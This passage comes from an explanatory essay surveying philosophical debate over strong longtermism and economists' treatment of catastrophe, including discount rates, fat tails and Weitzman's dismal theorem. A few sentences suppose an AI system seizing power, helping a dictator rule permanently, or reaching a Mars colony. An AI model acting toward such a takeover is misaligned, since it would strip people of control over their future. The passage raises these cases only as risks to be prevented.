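where E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happens, E(X) is its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly, and α is a large fraction such as 0.9. Suppose that E is 100 and E(X) is 0, and that the future is worth 5 under a permanent dictatorship and 100 if people overthrow it. Then E(C) is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The loss of 94.05 exceeds 90, so the takeover counts.

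Greaves refines the calculation of E(C) by counting only what the event would bring about, not what it would be evidence for. She does this because people who later discovered that the dictatorship was unbreakable would lower their estimate of the future, even though the discovery had not made anything worse.

The definition measures losses against immediate extinction, and Greaves acknowledges that it picks out very bad events only if early extinction would itself be enormously bad. If extinction would be only slightly bad, E − E(X) is small and quite minor losses would qualify. Philosophers who agree with Lenman or Finneron-Burns would need a different standard, though Greaves expects that even people who doubt that extinction would be bad would want a term for disasters such as a permanent dictatorship.

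## The argument over longtermism in philosophy journals

Someone can accept that human extinction would be enormously bad and still doubt that preventing it is the best use of money, because that also depends on how much the money would achieve. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, argued that spending on preventing extinction would achieve far more than the best ways of helping people now. Much of the later debate responds to their argument.

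### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim to the most important decisions people face, such as how a society or a donor should spend money when no cause is fixed in advance. They argue that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they take to begin about a hundred years from now. Every such option also does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Both parts of the claim are about the results people can reasonably expect when they choose, not the actual results.

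Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bed nets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate the expected number of future people. Most of this number comes from a few scenarios with enormous populations, since even a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They also repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which is ten billion people a century for a million years.

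One objection to longtermism is that the effects of an action fade or become unpredictable long before most future people are born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some states of the world persist once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, and survival also tends to continue, so an action that makes survival more likely has effects that do not fade.

They estimate that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide has about a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. Multiplying the three figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion. They put the cost of finding every remaining asteroid of this size at no more than $1.2 billion, so $100 pays for one twelve-millionth of the reduction. With 10²⁴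 future lives at stake, that is worth about 300,000 lives. The table also gives their results for two other causes.

| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
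| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate of the future's size, only work on AI does better than bed nets, and the figures for that work have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They consider both numbers conservative but acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence of what the spending would achieve.

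The AI example also strengthens Greaves and MacAskill's case to philosophers who see no loss when happy people never exist. If an AI system seized power, or helped a dictator hold it forever, a huge population might still exist and live badly. Preventing that would improve lives rather than add more. The argument does assume that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill say that almost all moral philosophers agree, while economists are more divided.

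They add a principle about high stakes to get from what is best to what people ought to do. Under this principle, people ought to choose an option close to the best when far more good is at stake than usual, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and the choice would not violate a serious moral constraint. The principle does not require utilitarianism, so a person who thinks torture is always wrong, or that parents may always save their own child first, can accept it.

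### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepted total utilitarianism and expected value for the sake of argument and objected to the calculation. In *High risk, low reward*, which *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in 2023, he supposes that each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gains the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it. The expected value of the future is then

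v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving the present century secures v and leaves the same prospects ahead, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk cancels out, so a 10% cut is worth the same whether r is high or low. With r at 20%, the cut raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Surviving is worth 5v, so the gain is 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. With r at 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards.

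This is awkward for people who say both that existential risk is very high, as Ord does, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, higher risk makes it worth less. Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.5v, and if value grows with the square of that number, it gains 4.5v. If value stays constant, cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which no known policy could do, gains only about 0.56v.

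These figures are small only by comparison with longtermist ones. If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.1v is a billion lives, and whether that is good value depends on the cost. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. With a constant 20% risk, that would save 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100, twice the 0.025 that bed nets save. But a fifth of the gain falls in this century, leaving 0.04 lives per $100 for the far future, which is not many times the figure for bed nets. The objection therefore weakens the case for strong longtermism more than the case for spending on existential risk. Thorstad allows that some of this spending might be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, a possibility that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have examined in economic terms.

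### Whether the danger will pass

The value is far higher if the danger is temporary. Suppose again that the risk this century is 20% and somebody cuts it by a tenth, to 18%, but that humanity, if it survives the century, faces no further risk for a million centuries. Survival is then worth about a million v, so raising its chance by two percentage points is worth 20,000v. This is 200,000 times the value of the same reduction in the earlier case. Almost all of the value therefore comes from the assumption that the danger will pass. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's.

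The hypothesis that existential risk will fall after a dangerous period has to take a fairly strong form. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming that risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
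| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The values in the last column are all low because people who survive this century must survive another 49 dangerous ones. At a 20% risk per century, their chance of doing so is about 1 in 56,000.

*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons to expect a short period of danger. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or how far risk would fall. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at 1 in 10,000, out of a total existential risk of 1 in 6. A hostile AI system that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars.

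Thorstad is more impressed by an economic argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2020. As people grow richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Aschenbrenner showed that, under certain conditions, the best allocation of resources drives risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries are unlikely to spend the ideal amount on safety when most of the benefit goes to foreigners and later generations.

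In a footnote, he sets aside the further argument that advanced AI could end the danger by managing all the other risks. This is a large omission, because AI is the risk for which Greaves and MacAskill report the highest returns. Someone who expects such systems within decades, and thinks they will be either fatal or protective, has a reason to believe in a short time of perils.

The best defence of the hypothesis is that even a small chance of its being true would make the cut very valuable. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad from the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If someone gives only a 1% chance to the version in which risk vanishes for a million centuries, the cut is worth at least 1% of 20,000v, or 200v, which is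 2,000 times its value under constant risk. That version accounts for most of the cut's expected value unless its probability is below about 1 in 200,000.

The same reasoning applies if the risk is constant but unknown. Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which implies that humanity will last about 1,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high, and a risk of 0.01% a year implies about 10,000 years. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the same as with a constant risk of 0.018% a year. The more optimistic view counts for more because it implies more future people.

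This is a good reply to the claim that pessimism makes existential risk unimportant. But it means that a pessimist who funds work on existential risk does so mainly for the sake of a future they consider unlikely.

### Errors in estimating the benefits

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), published in *Ethics* the following year, applied similar reasoning to particular estimates. Bostrom had argued that, with 10¹⁶ lives still to come, lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that if humanity escapes the catastrophe, it survives for a billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires the risk in every century to be below about two in a million. People today may be able to make this century safer,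 but they have little control over risks a million centuries from now.

Thorstad's other main example is the study of pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that Greaves and MacAskill used for their own estimate. It considers a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. On one of the study's three models of that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this, assuming that humanity also faces other dangers, with a total risk of 20% a century, and that the programme reduces the pandemic risk only in the present century. The cost rose to $35,000 to $100,000. With a total risk of 1%, it was $1,800 to $5,000, still far more than the roughly $100 he estimates for the best global health programmes.

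He also questions the size of the future population. Longtermists often assume that humanity will fill the space available to it, but birth rates in most rich countries have been below replacement level for decades. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears projected that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman. That is thousands of times fewer than the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates. The projection assumes that nothing reverses the trend over many centuries, and Thorstad cautions against being too certain of it.

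### Unpredictable effects and tiny probabilities

In Thorstad's models, the danger of later extinction lowers the value of survival. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023) includes a similar danger in its comparison of two ways to spend $1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, spending the money on public health in poor countries yields 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on pandemic research slightly raises the chance that humanity survives, but in any later year an unrelated event may cancel that benefit, for example by causing extinction.

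In one version, humans begin to settle other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. The research does more good if the risk of later extinction is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad added the assumption that settlers need a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

Christian Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is strong for people who simply maximize expected value, because there is some small chance that humanity's future is both safe and enormous. But he also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, nearly all of the expected value comes from minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits.

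Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide everything. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Greaves and MacAskill consider this objection one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

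Their reply relies on work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The argument starts with a modest benefit that is certain. Making the benefit much larger but very slightly less probable seems an improvement. After enough such steps, the benefit is gigantic and its probability is almost zero, and if every step was an improvement, this final gamble is better than the original certain benefit. Anyone who rejects that conclusion, and who thinks "better than" carries over from step to step, must say that at some point no increase in the benefit could make up for a tiny fall in its probability. That position also has strange consequences.

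Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities may not be so small. Cyclists reasonably wear helmets even though their risk of death is about one in a million per 35 miles, and spending $1 billion on AI could give society a better than one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. They concede that the defence is weaker for individuals. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. Fanaticism is therefore a greater problem for the private donors whom effective altruists usually try to persuade than for governments.

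Andreas Mogensen raised a different worry, about cluelessness, in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. If the evidence on long-run effects is too weak to support a single probability, a reasonable person may have to work with a range of them. One permissive rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every probability in the range. If funding AI safety does anywhere from slightly more harm than good to a thousand times as much good as buying bed nets, neither option is better throughout the range, so the donor may choose either. The difficulty extends beyond longtermist causes, because bed nets also affect population and economic growth for centuries.

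Greaves and MacAskill deny that the uncertainty is so deep. They accept that nobody can foresee how a shopping trip will affect the distant future, but they think such effects cancel out. Research on AI safety, they argue, is more likely to have its intended effect than the opposite one. They also think it unreasonable for the range of probabilities to include any so low that $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives. They say they are less sure of this than of their claims about single probabilities, and they count cluelessness among the weakest points of their case. Their example of a medieval longtermist shows why, since such a person might have supported spreading Christianity by force without ever having thought about the benefits of science.

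### Risk aversion and the claims of individuals

Greaves and MacAskill argue that risk aversion strengthens their case, since a cautious person has more reason to guard against catastrophe. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Monist*'s issue on existential risk. He pointed out that humanity might survive into a long and miserable future, which would be worse than extinction.

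If survival has a 60% chance of leading to a happy future worth 100 and a 40% chance of a miserable one worth −100, and extinction is worth 0, then the expected value of survival is 20. A risk-averse rule of the kind Pettigrew discusses starts from the worst outcome and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. If it squares that chance, survival is worth −100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28, and extinction looks preferable. Pettigrew presents this result as a problem for longtermists who accept both their theory of value and a reasonable aversion to risk, not as a recommendation to hasten extinction. Longtermists can avoid the problem by arguing that terrible futures are very unlikely, or by working to prevent those futures instead of extinction.

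In her 2025 chapter "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People", Emma Curran objects to the way longtermism adds up benefits to different people. Many philosophers think that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's death, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as the dying person's. Curran argues that future people's claims to longtermist projects are similarly weak, because the projects give any particular future person only a minute chance of a benefit. The vast total benefit comes from adding up an enormous number of these claims. Someone who refuses to add them up can put the strong claims of people in need today first.

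Greaves and MacAskill reply that the refusal has implausible implications. A single Briton who enlisted in the Second World War, or a single voter in a general election, gives any other person only a tiny expected benefit, but some such people plainly had a duty to act. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that nobody in these cases gives up a chance to save many identified lives. This difference is important, but it matters less for a bed-net charity, whose donors seldom know which children would otherwise have died. Curran's objection is strongest where identifiable patients need treatment now.

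### Criticism outside the journals

Several philosophers addressed a wider public, especially after MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* appeared in 2022. Kieran Setiya of MIT reviewed it in the *Boston Review* and defended the intuition that creating additional happy people does not in itself make the world better. He was disputing a premise that philosophers also dispute in their journals. Setiya can share MacAskill's concern about pandemics while rejecting the calculation that ranks it above everything else.

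Other critics reject the method as well, and a better estimate of extinction risk would not answer their objections. Amia Srinivasan published her criticism in a 2015 review of an earlier book by MacAskill, before most of the longtermist literature appeared. She objected to the movement's impersonal standpoint and complained that it asks what an individual donor should do but leaves the political and economic causes of suffering largely unexamined. Alice Crary, of the New School for Social Research, makes a related argument in *Radical Philosophy*. She denies that anyone can see what matters morally from a detached, universal point of view, and thinks that ranking causes by measurable outcomes undervalues political movements whose results are hard to measure.

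*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, another critical review of MacAskill's book, attacks the idea that we should respond to something valuable by producing as much of it as possible. Johann Frick bases his account of why humanity should continue on much the same objection. *The Weight of Forever*, Peter Wolfendale's review in *The Philosopher*, likewise treats longtermism as an extension of effective altruism's habit of optimizing.

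### How far the debate has spread

Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, a peer-reviewed volume of 608 pages, in 2025. The University of Oxford paid to make it free to read. Greaves, a leading defender of longtermism, and Thorstad, its most persistent critic, edited it with the philosopher Jacob Barrett. The 30 chapters after the introduction cover whether longtermism is true, whether anyone can predict the far future, what priorities would follow and how institutions might change. They include Curran's chapter, Geruso and Spears's work on population decline, and a chapter on coping with short-sightedness by Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science at Columbia University.

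Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the central statement of strong longtermism, is the first chapter after the introduction in a book that one of them co-edited. It had circulated since 2019 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, with a revised version in 2021. Thorstad's objections appeared in two of the most selective journals in moral philosophy. Editors there evidently considered the position important enough to refute, which is better evidence of academic attention than publication in a sympathetic volume, though it is not evidence of agreement.

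The range of participants is narrower than the list of journals suggests. Private donors largely funded the institute, where Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen, Tarsney, Thorstad and Barrett all worked. Pettigrew and Curran were based elsewhere, but the institute circulated early versions of their criticisms as working papers. It clearly did not require its researchers to agree, but because it employed people on both sides, the lively exchange may show only that the institute was good at producing debate. Its closure removed the main source of that work.

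Supporters were also among the volume's first readers. In *Summary thread*, Tremlett (2025) invited contributors to introduce their chapters on the Effective Altruism Forum for people entering an essay competition about the book.

Recent work from other universities includes *The Problem with Longtermism* (2023), a critical paper in the Polish journal *Ethics in Progress* by B.V.E. Hyde, a philosopher affiliated with Leeds and Durham. It begins with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. The 2025 papers by Owen Clifton and Melinda Roberts also came from elsewhere, but they address why extinction would be bad, a question philosophers were debating decades before the institute opened. Neither paper depends on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what $100 can achieve.

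## How economists treat catastrophe: discount rates and fat tails

Before the term "longtermism" existed, economists argued at length about whether a benefit in the distant future should count as much as the same benefit today. Their argument was about climate policy, where people pay now to prevent damage that may come centuries later.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates by using a discount rate, the percentage by which goods lose value for each year that people must wait for them. The standard formula goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

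r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on goods, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, another dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The product ηg therefore discounts later consumption because later people will be richer. δ (delta) is pure time preference, which discounts welfare itself merely because it comes later. Ramsey thought this discount ethically indefensible.

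Over long periods, small differences in the discount rate, r, greatly change the present value of preventing damage. With δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3% a year, r is 1.4%, and preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today. Keeping η at 1 but raising δ to 3% and growth to 2% brings r to 5% and reduces that value to about $7,600.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

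The first set of numbers comes from the Stern Review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government in 2006. The Stern Review called for rapid cuts in emissions. Stern's team held that later generations have the same moral claim as the present one, so they rejected pure time preference except to account for the possibility that there will be no later generations. If humanity faces a constant extinction rate of δ per year, a benefit that arrives in t years has to be multiplied by the probability that anyone survives to enjoy it, e^(−δt).

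Stern's team therefore used their extinction risk of 0.1% a year as δ. This implies about a 9.5% chance of human extinction within a century (1 − e^(−0.1)). Existential-risk researchers have since published estimates of a similar size. Ord's estimate of one in six over the next century is roughly 0.18% a year, though it covers more than extinction.

Ord treats a high risk as a reason to spend money on lowering it, whereas in the Stern Review a higher risk makes future damage count for less. Thorstad later used that effect against longtermists. The Stern Review also takes the risk as given, so no policy in its analysis can change it. Other economists built models in which people can pay to reduce it.

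William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had modelled climate policy for decades, replied within weeks. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he remarked that extinction estimates "only vaguely justified" the 0.1% rate. He offered no estimate of his own and treated the rate as practically zero. He objected instead to what such a low rate implies.

A low δ therefore puts most of the weight on the distant future. When η is 1 and damage takes a fixed share of income, the greater wealth of later people cancels out, because they lose more dollars but each dollar matters less to them. Only δ then discounts the damage. At a δ of 0.1%, 82% of the total weight falls more than two centuries from now, compared with about 0.25% at a constant 3%.

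Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would lower world output by 0.01% from 2200 on. He calculated that, by the Stern Review's method, removing it would be worth 15% of a year's world consumption, or about $7 trillion. Even a 10% chance of the wrinkle would justify spending $1 trillion. He found this absurd and thought the same reasoning could be dangerous elsewhere, since governments might start wars over threats they expected in two or three centuries.

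He also argued that δ and η should together fit the returns people earn on investments. If capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, then an η of 1 requires a δ of 3%, and a δ of zero requires an η of 2.5. Stern's team had chosen low values for both, which implies that people save far more than they do. Nordhaus tested the combinations in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy.

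| Assumptions | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|
| δ starts at 3%, η is 1 (Nordhaus's usual values) | $17.12 |
| δ is 0.1%, η is 1 (the Stern Review's values) | $159 |
| δ is 0.1%, η is 2.25 (refitted to market data) | $19.55 |

The last row shows that someone can give every generation's welfare nearly equal weight and still recommend a slow start if later generations will be much richer. The Stern Review projected that consumption per person would grow from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200. Nordhaus pointed out that it would still reach about $81,000 in the review's high-damage case, and he saw no compelling ethical reason for poorer people today to make large sacrifices for people that rich.

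A defender of Stern can reply that market returns show how people trade off their own consumption over time, not what they owe to people who cannot yet take part in markets. The assumption of growing wealth is a more serious weakness. In a real catastrophe, g would be negative, so ηg would give later losses more weight.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, built an argument on that possibility. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered only two dates, the present and a time about two centuries ahead. In his main example, the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation s. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, so it is worth more to poorer people. If economists know s, the Ramsey rule gains one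 term:

r = δ + ηg − ½η²s²

Uncertainty lowers the discount rate, r, because extra goods would be especially valuable if the future turned out badly. So far the result is conventional, and r is finite.

But economists have to estimate s from a limited record, and averaging over its possible values changes the shape of the distribution. If s is equally likely to be 1 or 3, an outcome at least nine units below the mean has a probability of about 1 in 1,500. Under a single bell curve with the same variance, the probability would be about 1 in 35,000.

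If s had only two possible values, the tail would still become thin further out. Weitzman allowed s to take any positive value, with large values increasingly unlikely. After any finite number of observations, the bell curve then becomes a Student's t-distribution. The two curves look similar in the middle, but the t-distribution has fat tails, where the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

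The "dismal theorem" follows from two rates of change. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the probability of reaching that level shrinks only as a power of its distance from the mean, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. More data make the tail thinner but never make this value finite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have to insure the future against catastrophe.

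The MIT economist Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming by the end of the century. Both give nearly the same chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Thin tail (exponential distribution) | Fat tail (Pareto distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
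| 15°C | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20°C, the fat-tailed probability is almost 400 times the thin-tailed one. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is right.

Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C. Including the gases that warming would release from soils raised the 7°C threshold to about 11.5°C. He settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these numbers "wildly uncertain". In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming. That range makes Weitzman's extremes look less likely, though it does not include the extra gases from soils.

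The economic estimates were no more certain at such temperatures. DICE projected that 10°C of warming would cost only 19% of output. Weitzman complained that modellers reached such figures by extending a curve fitted to damage at 2 or 3°C, and that another curve that fitted equally well could give far worse results. He recommended more research on the worst outcomes, including emergency methods of cooling the planet, rather than spending everything on the climate. He also wanted economists to be more candid about how little their cost-benefit estimates could settle.

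### How the bound decides the answer

Weitzman himself removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies and nothing worse can happen. The minimum depends on a number λ (lambda), the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of death. For an individual, λ is about 100, so a person would give up 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk. For a whole civilization, Weitzman thought it would be much higher. If η is 2, his assumptions imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of the end is

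w = λq/(1 + λq)

With q at 0.5%, people should give up 33% of consumption if λ is 100, 83% if it is 1,000 (Weitzman's example) and 98% if it is 10,000. The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. To choose it, an economist has to decide how much worse the end of civilization would be than the deaths of the people then alive, the question Parfit had put to philosophers.

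In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) illustrated the problem with earthquakes. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. As they consider rarer and stronger earthquakes, the best distance will usually level off. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so there would be no best distance.

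For that to happen, the loss of welfare must become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic. Someone who accepted it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in ten followed by a million zeros. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when prevention is extremely expensive.

The expected loss is infinite only if the tail is also fat enough. Nordhaus worked out a case in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever η is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite when k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and η is 3.5. Weitzman's version does not depend on such details because he put the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which is a much stronger assumption than a fat tail in consumption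 itself. It implies that, in the far tail, each further halving of consumption is only slightly less likely than the one before.

Nordhaus also questioned Weitzman's assumption that people could learn so little. Evidence from ancient climates sets an upper limit, though a high one, on how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. In two databases of past collapses in consumption, the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. But such records cover only countries that survived to keep statistics, so they are weak evidence about an unrecoverable collapse.

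His last objection was that the theorem includes no policy. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, the danger from them might be immense and still have no bearing on what a government should do.

Pindyck focused on the bound. In his model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its former level, so 10°C of warming destroys 91% of it. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 + T)² times as much as without warming. Pindyck let this value rise up to a certain temperature and then held it constant. The next table uses his formulas to give the expected value of an extra unit under each of the two distributions above. This value determines how much people should pay to limit warming.

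| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending, because it makes moderately bad warming of about 3°C more likely. Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin gives little guidance by itself, because a considerable chance of a terrible outcome justifies insurance under either distribution. In a separate paper, *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2012), he fitted distributions to existing studies and found that people should generally give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming.

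Weitzman responded to Nordhaus in March 2009 with a discussion paper, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and all three economists contributed to a journal symposium in 2011. There Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. He had already answered the main objection in the original article, where he wrote that anyone can remove the infinity with a bound, but the result then depends on a bound that nobody understands.

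Pindyck is right that an infinite value is no guide to policy and comes from an implausible assumption about welfare. But his formulas also show that once the temperature limit is above 10°C, raising it further hardly changes the thin-tailed answer, while the fat-tailed answer keeps rising. An economist who believes in fat tails therefore has to judge how bad the very worst outcomes would be.

### Catastrophe in law and finance

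Weitzman took his definition of catastrophe from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, an American judge and leading figure in the economic analysis of law. Posner meant a very unlikely event whose harm would be so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". The book was an early attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to these dangers as a group. In this approach, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Posner acknowledged that the probability is often unknown, a difficulty Weitzman later tried to treat mathematically.

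Weitzman listed other possible disasters, many of which Posner had discussed: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems, nuclear proliferation and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves). An existential-risk researcher could have written the same list. Weitzman considered climate change the most worrying, though he admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

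He defended the ranking in detail against only two alternatives, asteroid strikes and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations like those in modified crops, so both risks have thinner tails than climate change. He made no such comparison with pandemics or runaway computers, the kinds of danger that Ord ranks well above climate change.

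In 2006 Robert Barro, also at Harvard, revived the economist Thomas Rietz's idea that investors demand high returns on shares because they fear rare economic disasters. Barro counted falls in output of at least 15% during the twentieth century, most of them connected with the world wars and the Great Depression, and estimated the chance of one at just under 2% a year. Such research concerns disasters that leave investors alive and some assets more valuable than others. Extinction would destroy shares and safe bonds alike, so fear of it cannot explain why shares return more than bonds.

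These economists rarely used the work of existential-risk researchers. Neither Nordhaus's critique of the Stern Review nor Weitzman's 2009 article cites any of them, although Weitzman thanked the mathematician Olle Häggström, who later wrote a book on the subject. The separation was still visible in 2025, when a survey by Jehn and colleagues found ten clusters of research, none of them in economics.

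Pindyck is a partial exception. In a footnote, he refers readers to Posner's book and to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* for examples of other catastrophes, which he needs for an argument about budgets. Suppose people face 12 possible catastrophes and would pay 10% of national income to avoid any one of them if it were the only danger. Paying that much for each of the 12 would take 120% of income, so they cannot decide what to pay to avoid one without considering the others.

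## What economists would pay to avoid extinction

Five years later, Martin and Pindyck (2015) devoted a full paper, *Averting Catastrophes*, to Pindyck's budget problem, asking which of several possible disasters a society should prevent. They measured the benefit by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption a society would give up, now and forever, to eliminate a danger.

### Why two worthwhile projects can make a bad pair

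In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. Martin and Pindyck set η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer, at 2 and ignore discounting. Welfare is then

−(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later)

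and a number closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

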